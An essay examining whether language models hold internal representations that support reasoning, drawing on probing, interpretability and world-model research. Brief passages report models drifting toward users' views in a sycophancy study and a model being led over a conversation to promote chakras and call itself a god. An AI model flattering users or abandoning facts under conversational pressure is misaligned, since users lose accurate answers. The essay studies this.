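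In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negations, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

Coherence isn't enough either. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement satisfies the equation. A probe that detects what most Westerners believe also satisfies it, and would be accurate on settled facts too. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore want a representation to meet all four standards.

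A probe may also fail on negated sentences because it was applied at the wrong layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two directions in a model's internal states. One separates true from false for affirmative sentences but reverses them for negated ones, while the other works for both. At layer 7 the first accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the second for about 10%, but by the middle layers the second accounted for more. Someone who probed only the early layers might wrongly conclude that the model had no coherent representation of truth.

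To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend something to take out in the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state. This would also be evidence of availability, since the question was about what to take, not whether the sentence is true.

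Uniformity differs from the other standards because it mainly helps the person reading the marker. A network could in principle mark truths about cities in one way and truths about plants in another, and use both without difficulty. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the requirement is pragmatic, and they note some evidence that current models fail to meet it even across affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Given such evidence, I would not trust a probe outside the topics it was trained on, but the evidence is little help in judging whether the marker is reliable for the model itself.

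None of the four standards covers persistence or updating. Herrmann and Levinstein left these out on purpose because philosophers agree less about how beliefs at different times should be related, and methods for measuring that relationship in models were immature. The omission matters for reasoning, which *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes as an ability that extends over time, in which earlier steps support later ones. A model could meet all four standards at every moment and still lose a premise between steps.

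### Changing what counts as true

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests a different kind of stability by measuring how much a probe's boundary between true and untrue statements moves when researchers change the definition of "true".

The study used 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, along with statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Some statements were true ("The city of Surat is located in India") and some were false. Others were neither, including *synthetic* statements about invented things that no model could have read about ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates") and *fictional* ones from well-known stories, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. As a control, the study added random vectors with the same overall statistics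 as real internal states.

The probe computes a score for each internal state **z**:

*f*(**z**) = **w** · **z** + *b*

The probe scores the model's internal state for each statement and classes the statement as true if the score is positive. The vector **w** is the "truth direction", and *b* sets the position of the boundary along it. Dies and colleagues first trained the probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved one of the other groups, such as the synthetic statements, into the "true" class and retrained the probe on the same internal states. The cosine similarity between the old and new **w** measures how far the direction turned, with 1 meaning no turn and 0 a right angle. The change in *b* measures how far the boundary shifted. They also counted how many of the probe's classifications changed.

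| Subject | Flips with synthetic statements counted as true | With fictional statements | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Medical treatments | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Synthetic statements also rotated the truth direction the most, often by nearly 90 degrees for word definitions. Most of the flips for word definitions were withdrawals, in which the probe stopped classifying a statement as true.

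Dies and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. Bikini Bottom appears in stories the models were trained on, and their internal states for fictional statements form a cluster well away from those for factual claims. Norminsk was not in the training data, and the states for synthetic statements lie close to those for factual claims, both true and false. A boundary that must include the synthetic statements therefore also divides the factual claims.

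This experiment changes the probe's labels, not the model, so it doesn't show that anything inside the model is unstable while it runs. A change in the truth direction can also be harmless. If a model represented truth along one direction and familiarity along another, a probe trained to class unfamiliar statements as true would tilt towards unfamiliarity, but it could still separate every true statement from every false one. The flipped verdicts are better evidence of a weakness, because they show that the probe could not fit the new class without changing some of its old verdicts.

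A later version of the study, with 21 models, partly answers this objection. Dies and colleagues also put the relabelled statements in the prompt, to be taken as true, and examined the models' own judgements. Synthetic statements often caused the most withdrawals in this test too. With the probe, however, withdrawals were almost always below 10%. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar statements therefore looks more secure than the 40.6% figure.

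### What happens over a long conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in representations while the model runs. They trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. A negative total means the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual.

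Telling the model that it was "opposite day", with a couple of examples, made the total negative. The probe may have only learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained a new probe that also had to work on opposite day, and used it while replaying two prepared conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

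The probe's readings for general science questions held up fairly well in both conversations, but those for questions about the topic under discussion reversed. The model's answers changed too, so the reversal was not just a matter of the probe becoming outdated. The model's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% on general questions, but from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras.

The model may not have lost track of the facts. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings changed back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. They changed much less after a plainly fictional science-fiction story. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits a model that is playing a role and whose internal states reorganise to suit that role.

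If so, the reversed readings may not be errors. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. A state that tracks what a character would say could be working correctly, and the network might still represent the facts accurately elsewhere. But then the state would not be purely a record of the facts, and any later step that used it as one would go wrong.

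The study covers only a few conversations. The researchers also measured the model's internal states after supplying the answer "Yes" or "No", which made it hard to check whether those states cause the model's answers. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and slight in the 4-billion-parameter one, so increasing a model's size doesn't seem to remove it.

### Is stability always good?

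Stability is a sensible criterion for reliability, because someone who relies on a premise at step ten of an argument needs it to mean what it meant at step one. Results from Shi and colleagues also suggest that facts with more stable internal states are easier to retrieve under new wording.

But a representation that never changes can't reflect new information, and it can be consistently wrong. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the small Gemma-3-1B had a higher stability score on mathematics than any of the four Qwen2.5 models, but it answered about 2% of the questions correctly, while they answered between 62% and 76%. Lampinen and colleagues call adaptation to context a "double-edged sword", since the flexibility that lets a model learn from a long document may also let a conversation mislead it.

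A better standard is that a representation should change for the right reasons. Bayesian probability gives one way to make this precise: after learning some evidence *E*, the new probability of a claim should equal its old probability conditional on *E*. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a shop opens on Sundays, and then reads a sign saying that it doesn't. Suppose such a sign would be there 95% of the time if the shop were closed on Sundays, and 1% of the time if it were open. The new probability should be:

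(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09

Suppose that, instead of the sign, a user asks "Are you sure?" and would be equally likely to ask this either way. The probability should stay at 90%. A model would be too pliable if it changed its probability in both cases, and too rigid if it did so in neither. Rewording tests like those of Shi and colleagues can detect only models that are too pliable, because the right answer never changes in these tests.

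Changes of verdict are harder to judge in real conversations. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 289 conversations over five turns and found that the model's verdict stayed the same throughout in only 31.5% of them. Models typically began with a balanced view and moved towards the user's side, which looks like changing for the wrong reasons. But a good argument from the user would be a right reason to change, and counting changes of verdict doesn't measure the quality of the arguments.

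Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, try to predict which beliefs a model will give up. They imagine a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile. To measure a belief's stability, they consider the other statements the model doesn't reject. The measure is the share of these statements that the model could take as given and still keep the belief. They estimate this share by probing the model's internal states for sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*", where *P* is the belief and *x* is one of the other statements.

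They tested 12 models on the same three subjects as the earlier study. When a user repeatedly challenged beliefs that the models held with similar confidence, the less stable beliefs changed more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. The measure therefore seems to capture something that confidence alone doesn't. The weakness in the Oslo case is that the model hasn't ruled out Sweden. The measure doesn't reward stubbornness there, since anyone who learned that Oslo was in Sweden *should* stop believing that it was in Norway. But a false belief can score as highly as a true one if the model's other beliefs support it.

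### Would people meet the standard?

People would not meet a strict coherence requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein note that human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent, citing a 1974 article by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one experiment it describes, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The number on the wheel influenced their estimates even though it was irrelevant to the question.

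Herrmann and Levinstein think people are still coherent enough for talk of beliefs to be useful, and they apply the same graded standard to models. How models compare with people on persistence depends on the timescale. People keep most of their beliefs from day to day but forget some things. A language model with fixed weights and no added memory starts every conversation in the same state, so it keeps what it learned in training but nothing from earlier conversations.

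Shi and colleagues cite neuroscience research suggesting that people and animals can perform well without a stable internal organisation. If that is right, a representation can change and still be reliable, provided that whatever reads it changes too. A probe trained at the start of a conversation doesn't change, so its results could suggest instability even when the system's own parts can still use the representation.

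## Does reasoning require internal representations at all?

The standards in the last section set how good a representation should be, but they don't establish whether a system needs one to reason. The first premise of the argument from wrong answers assumes that it does.

"Need" could mean several things. A machine with unlimited memory might be able to reason without internal representations even if one of realistic size could not. Even if a realistic machine could reason without them, existing language models might still rely on them.

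### Using the world as the model

The best-known case against the need for internal representations comes from robotics. Around 1990, Rodney Brooks, whose slogan was "the world is its own best model", criticised robots that built a complete internal model of their surroundings and planned with it before moving. A robot can instead look again whenever it needs to know something, and what it sees is up to date.

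Müller describes Allen, one of Brooks's robots, whose control system had layers of simple units that turned sensor readings into movements. The first layer kept Allen from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third made it explore distant places. Each layer acted only when the one below it wasn't busy. Allen had no central model or plan, but its behaviour looked purposeful.

Müller thinks the real novelty of these robots was their lack of central control, meaning that no single part gathered all the information and decided what to do. They did have something like representations. Brooks wrote that one robot, Allen, had an "internal representation" that treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force, and that another, Toto, had a map and tracked its own position on it. He later objected that critics often took his paper *Intelligence without Representation* to advocate no representation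 at all, as quoted in a historical review of the same title.

Müller doubts that Allen's states, or the symbols in a conventional AI program, represent anything *for the machine*. The programmers know what the symbols stand for, but the machine would run the same way if nobody did. By Harding's or Yetman's standards, though, Allen's sonar states probably represent obstacles, since they carry information about obstacles and steer the robot away from them.

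Brooks's approach could still be a guide to reasoning with less representation, but people often reason about things they can't look at. A chess player considering a bishop sacrifice can't see what would follow by looking at the board, which shows only the current position. Müller lists counterfactual thought, memory and language use among the abilities that seem hard to achieve without central representation.

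A language model can answer some questions by looking back at the text in its context window, which is the nearest thing it has to the world. If a story includes the sentence "Anna put the key in the drawer," a model can locate the key by retrieving that sentence. But suppose Ben then swaps the contents of the drawer and the box, and Carla takes the box to the attic. The key is now in the attic, but this isn't written anywhere in the story. The model must either work it out through intermediate results or have some way of going directly from the text to the answer.

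### Answers from a table

The most extreme way to skip the intermediate results is to store every answer in advance. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses like his aunt Bertha by looking up the conversation so far in a giant table and printing the reply stored there. The programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to some length, along with what Bertha might say next. If asked about the key, the machine would answer correctly, although nothing in it would keep track of the key.

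Whether this refutes the premise depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means giving good answers to reasoning problems, the machine reasons without representing the problem. If it means reaching a conclusion by steps that follow from one another, the machine doesn't reason, and any reasoning happened when the programmers filled in the table. Block took the second view and denied that the machine was intelligent. Either way, the example shows that right answers alone can't prove that a system has representations.

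Nobody could build such a table, because the number of possible inputs grows too fast with their length. If only ten words made sense at each point in a question, there would be 100 possible two-word openings and 10²⁰ possible twenty-word questions. Llama-3.2-1B has about 10⁹ parameters, so a table of the twenty-word questions would need about a hundred billion entries per parameter. A table of hundred-word questions would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

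A model could use a lookup table for small tasks. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, and a model with a billion parameters could get them all right by memorising them. But there are about 10⁴⁰ sums of two twenty-digit numbers, which is too many to memorise, so a model that reliably adds numbers that long must be doing something other than looking up the answers.

A plain table also has no entry for an input that its makers left out. Yetman uses this to argue that language models aren't just tables. The researchers who built Othello-GPT retrained it on games from which they had removed a quarter of the possible lines of play. When they tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the original. In another experiment, a language model saw sixty colour codes with their names and then had to name colours from a different part of the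 spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, against 13% by chance. It did about as well, at 36%, after the researchers rotated all the codes, which made the pairings unfamiliar but kept the relations between colours the same.

Someone could defend the lookup table by letting it match inputs approximately. Yetman considers a translation program that groups words by the pairs of letters in them. It translates "kitty", a word it has not encountered before, as *chaton* because "kitty" shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than with any other word it has stored. Yetman replies that such a program compares its input with stored representations of letter pairs, so it still uses representations. This seems right, but the program represents spelling, and a critic who says that language models have no representation of cats could accept everything Yetman says about it.

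### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue against Brooks in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

The environment in their proof has a finite number of states, and each action moves it from its current state to another with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The "world model" is an estimate of the transition probabilities, or how likely a given action in a given state is to lead to each possible next state.

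A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in sequence, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

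The agent can be imperfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues show that someone who knows only which actions this agent chooses for which goals can work out every transition probability approximately. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, then for *n* greater than 1:

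|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time (*P* = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / 9), or about 0.24, if the agent can handle goals of depth 11. At depth 101, the error is at most √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.07. A much worse agent, with δ = 0.9, would have to handle goals of depth 901 for the same bound of about 0.07.

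The bound is less informative about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the possible error at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. The agent might have learned nothing about that transition and still be good at its goals.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by giving the agent either-or choices. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that sometimes opens a hatch, and a researcher wants to know how often it does. The researcher gives the robot the goal of pulling the lever 20 times and having the hatch open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The robot must commit to one alternative with its first action, say by pressing a red button for "at most *k*" or a blue one for "more than *k*".

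When *k* is 0, a good agent will normally press blue, because the hatch is likely to open at least once. When *k* is 20, it will press red, because the hatch can't open more than 20 times. It will switch somewhere in between. If the hatch opens 35% of the time, the chance of more than six openings is about 58% and the chance of more than seven is about 40%. The best agent therefore switches to red at *k* = 7, which matches the hatch's probability because 7/20 is 0.35. With more pulls, the switching point gives a more precise estimate of the probability, so the error shrinks as the depth grows. A less competent agent may choose wrongly when the alternatives are almost equally likely, so its switching point is less exact.

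This method fails for an agent that pursues only immediate goals. Suppose the robot wants the hatch to open and gets one pull on either of two levers. It only needs to know which lever works more often. It would make the same choice if the levers worked 60% and 50% of the time or 90% and 10%, so its choice doesn't reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that the choices of an agent that is perfect at such goals can't be used to put any useful limit on the transition probabilities.

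They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to it. They still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the full state of the environment. The failure rate δ must be below 0.5, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could press red or blue at random every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. In this version, *n* pulls of the lever require goals of depth 2*n* + 1. With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, 100 pulls give an error of at most about 0.08.

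The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that after its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the lever. It only has to know in advance which alternative is more likely. The result also depends on defining the goals by the true state of the environment, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, an agent that couldn't tell states apart wouldn't need to know any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

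### Where is the recovered model?

The theorem is a good argument against Brooks's slogan. Even an agent that can look at the world at every step must encode how the world would respond to actions it hasn't yet taken, because looking doesn't provide that information.

But the theorem is weaker evidence for *internal representations* than the paper's title suggests. Richens and colleagues say it proves that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. A robot with its own version of Block's table, which lists the best action for every goal and history, would meet the theorem's conditions. A researcher could therefore recover the transition probabilities from the robot's choices. Whoever wrote the table presumably needed to know those probabilities, but the robot would only look up actions.

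The robot also doesn't need a single internal state that holds the probability. It only chooses between red and blue for each value of *k*, and the researcher with the lever arrives at 0.35 by comparing those choices. A network with one internal estimate of the probability could make all these choices, but so could a network with a separate rule for each *k*. Richens and colleagues point out that a capable agent's activations must encode the model, since they determine its actions. This is true of the activations taken together over many goals, but it doesn't follow that one state carries the estimate and later layers use it, which is what Lepori and colleagues would look for in a deployable representation.

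The theorem also concerns a different kind of knowledge from what seems to be missing in the apple experiment. In the original version, the agent sees the current state of the environment directly and needs to know how actions change it. A language model that miscounts apples may have learned that adding an apple raises the total by one, but fail to keep track of the current total.

Another reason to expect a network to develop shared internal representations is that they can be simpler than the alternatives. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) compare solving a task directly from input to output with first recovering the hidden variables that produced the input. They write every function as a sum of products of inputs that are each +1 or −1, and measure its complexity by the largest number of inputs in any one product.

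For a single task, the direct route is provably at least as simple as recovering the hidden variables first. With many tasks, the network can recover the hidden variables once and use them for every task. This is simpler overall if the total reduction in complexity across tasks exceeds *d*², where *d* is the number of hidden variables. If there are 10 hidden variables and each task becomes simpler by 2, a shared representation is simpler once there are more than 50 tasks.

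The proof assumes that training finds the simplest solution by this measure, which is at best roughly true of real networks. Still, predicting ordinary text involves many tasks, so the result makes it more plausible that language models learn shared representations.

### Two steps in one forward pass

Researchers can also look inside existing models to see whether they use intermediate representations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about "the capital of the state containing Dallas", and it answered "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas, capitals and Austin, like one entry in a table.

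Lindsey and colleagues built a second network that approximately reproduces the model's internal states, using 30 million components called features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. They traced how features influenced one another and found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

They then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas weakened too, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had a deployable representation of the state, which later computation used to pick the matching capital.

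This result doesn't show that the model always works this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. A model with a strong enough shortcut could answer correctly without the intermediate step.

In another of their examples, the model forms a representation well before it needs it. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing them changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the researchers inserted a different planned word into 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always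 plan or because their method missed some plans.

To recall a fact in two steps, a model must identify the intermediate item, such as Texas, early enough for the remaining layers to look up a fact about it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a model trained on two-step facts by converting its internal vectors into predictions at each layer, as Venkatesh did with the apple prompt. By layer 5, the intermediate item had a high probability at the position of the first relation (the equivalent of "the state containing"). The paper treats this layer as the transition between the two steps.

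Large models can struggle even with simple two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test with seven short sentences: three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asks for a birth year. To answer, a model has to find the right pair of people and then look up the year. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, barely beat the 33.3% they would get by guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that small advantage.

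The Dallas prompt may be easier because the model learned both facts in training, whereas the birth years are new to it. Either way, the ability to form and use an intermediate representation in one forward pass seems to develop late and break easily, at least for facts given in the prompt.

### Sums by many partial rules

Arithmetic is a harder case for the view that models reason with representations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, including Llama3-8B, complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find the components that produce the answer, they used activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its value from a different problem and measures how the answer changes. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most problems.

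Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. If one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers from 140 to 160 and a third favours numbers ending in 8, then 158 is the only number favoured by all three.

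Nikankin and colleagues called this set of rules a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums those rules applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. The model still got many of these sums right because other rules supported the same answer.

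They also compared sums that the model got right with sums it got wrong. The failures didn't come from a shortage of rules, since the sums it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly used separate paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated that the total was near 92, while another determined that it ended in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. The features for adding 6 and 9 also helped with very different tasks, such as predicting the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with those for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

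The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards outputting "9", but other features indicated that there was another step, and the model correctly answered 27.

A later study suggests there is more order behind the partial rules. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and also Llama3.1-8B. They found that each model places numbers along a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The line tracks the size of the number. The position on one circle repeats every 10 numbers, so it gives the last digit. The other circles repeat every 2, 5 and 100 numbers.

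A model can add numbers by adding angles on a circle. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, 36 is at six tenths of a turn, or 216°, and 59 is at nine tenths, or 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, and 180° stands for a last digit of 5. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small transformer that adds in much the same way, and explains why one circle isn't enough. If the right answer is 13, a single circle also gives high scores to 12 and 14. Using several circles, with the numbers going round each at a different speed, makes the right answer stand out.

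To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched it into runs on different sums. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching the complete internal state. A baseline with the same number of dimensions, chosen to capture the most variation in the internal states, raised it by 6.13. They then traced the steps in GPT-J and found that attention carries the two numbers to the final position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

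The helix isn't a complete explanation, since it did worse than the baseline on three of five other numerical tasks. GPT-J still got 19.5% of the additions wrong, and the patching experiments don't explain those errors because they used only sums that the models got right.

The two accounts may be more compatible than they sound. Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons respond to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the representation of numbers that those neurons take as input. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could be responding to a position on the ten-number circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could model the inputs to individual neurons using the helix. So a network might have a fairly unified representation of numbers and still use many partial rules to get an answer from it.

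### Are heuristics an alternative to representation?

Yetman gives an example of someone who succeeds by acting in line with a rule she doesn't represent. Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, and she has never gone there from where she is. She might have a map, on her phone or in her head. But suppose that taking every right turn in this town leads to the school, and that Maha turns right out of habit when she is lost. She would then reach the school even though nothing in her head represents the rule or the school's location.

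The same could be true of a language model. BERT, an early Google model, tended to judge that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. By that rule, "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". BERT did well on common tests, where the shortcut usually works, and badly on a test designed to expose it. One of Yetman's conditions for representation is that it supports robust behaviour, and he thinks whether a rule like BERT's meets this condition depends on the range of cases one wants to explain. The rule can help explain BERT's success on the common tests, but it is poor evidence that the model understands the sentences.

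These examples show that a system can follow a heuristic without representing *the heuristic*, but the states that carry it out can still represent something. A neuron that is active when the answer is between 150 and 180 carries information about the answer, and the model uses that information. Such neurons can also be wrong. Nikankin and colleagues describe one that responds to most arithmetic problems with an even first number but not to 226 − 68. These neurons seem to meet all three of Harding's criteria, so a bag of heuristics is better described as many small representations than as an alternative to representation.

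A bag of heuristics lacks a single record that every part of the system uses. Brooks's robots were similar, with internal states that tracked obstacles but no central model. A bag of heuristics would not satisfy Marcus, who wants one persistent model that the system can update. When a fact changes, a system with one record has to change it in only one place, whereas a system with many partial rules may update some rules but not others. A system of partial rules may also have no rule for an unusual case.

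The first premise is therefore plausible only in a modest form. A system of realistic size that handles unfamiliar problems almost certainly needs internal states that carry information about those problems and affect what it does next. Neither the theorem nor the experiments show that it needs a single, stable model of each problem. A researcher who fails to find one complete count of the apples in a failing model may have missed several partial counts.

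## Can written reasoning stand in for an internal representation?

A model that relies on many partial rules may have no single internal record of a problem, but it can write one out. If the model can use that text in place of an internal record, it could reason well despite a poor internal memory, and the lack of a lasting internal record would be weaker evidence that it can't reason.

### What writing adds

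Writing results down lets a model take more steps in a row than its layers allow. Suppose five cups are in a row with a ball under the second. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, then 4 and 1. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces 5, 5, 4, 1. Each position depends only on the previous position and the next swap, so the work per step stays the same however long the list is.

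A model that has to answer at once can still avoid going through the swaps one by one. Some layers can combine neighbouring swaps. In a list of four, the first two might take a ball from position 2 to 5, and the last two from 5 to 1. Later layers can then join these results to get from 2 to 1. Four swaps need two rounds of combining, eight need three, and 1,000 need ten. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only so many rounds, so it should fail on a long enough list. This method never produces the ball's position after three swaps, so a researcher looking for a running record might not find one even though the answer is right.

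The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved that transformers of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if they produce no intermediate tokens. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of simple gates, including gates that take a majority vote. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, tracking five cups through arbitrarily long lists of swaps is not in this class.

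How much intermediate tokens help depends on how many the model may write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can track any system with a finite number of states, including the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may not find that setting. They also don't rule out any particular short list.

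### Keeping something in mind without writing it

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model can't write the state down. "Latent state persistence" is the paper's term for the ability to choose something, keep it and work on it without ever expressing it. The study covered 17 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, though not every model took every test.

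In the first test, a user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After an acknowledgement that the model has thought of one, the user asks whether it is, say, 4. Each conversation contains one such question, and the researchers ran each question 200 times. A player who has picked a number and answers honestly will say yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so the rates of "yes" must satisfy:

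P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05 because they almost always answered no. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64. Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.98, and one version of GPT-4o, at 1.085, came close to the correct total of 1. But that version of GPT-4o scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. When models did answer yes, the number was most often 7.

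A total far from 1 shows that a model hasn't picked a number or isn't answering honestly about it. A total near 1 is very weak evidence that it has picked one, because a model that picked nothing and said yes to every question with 10% probability would also score 1.

In the second test, the model supposedly has one of 60 objects in mind and answers up to 250 questions comparing that object with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. The model fails when no object on the list fits all its answers. GPT-4o gave about 75 answers on average before contradicting itself and completed 13.5% of 200 games. GPT-4o mini averaged 41 answers and completed none.

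Huang and colleagues blame these contradictions on the lack of a hidden object, but one of their controls suggests that this is a small part of the problem. They told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of all the objects, so it had nothing to keep in mind. Most of the failures remained, with the model still contradicting itself in 72.5% of games.

The third test is a magician's routine. The model picks four numbers, say 5, 2, 9 and 4, and repeats them to get 5 2 9 4 5 2 9 4. It moves the first number to the end, giving 2 9 4 5 2 9 4 5, and then moves the first three somewhere between the remaining numbers, which leaves a 5 at each end. It sets the first 5 aside and follows more instructions that eliminate every number except the other 5. At the end it has to name both numbers, which should match.

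Without written reasoning, nine of the 11 models with a score passed less than 6% of the time. The best, Llama-3.1-405B, passed 26% of the time. When the researchers asked for a chain of thought, the ordinary models that gave usable answers passed between 3% and 33% of the time. Among the reasoning models, o4-mini passed 36% of the time, QwQ-32B 90% and DeepSeek-R1 100%. A model that recognised the trick could pass by naming any number twice, but the improvement fits the view that models can follow the routine once the numbers are written down.

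Written text can stand in for an internal representation even when it is hidden from the other player in a game. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reports that agents with access only to the public conversation often scored near zero at keeping a secret word consistent. Software that retrieved earlier parts of the conversation didn't help, because the word had never been written there. Agents with a private notepad, typically holding under 100 tokens, stayed consistent.

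### Unable, or never required to?

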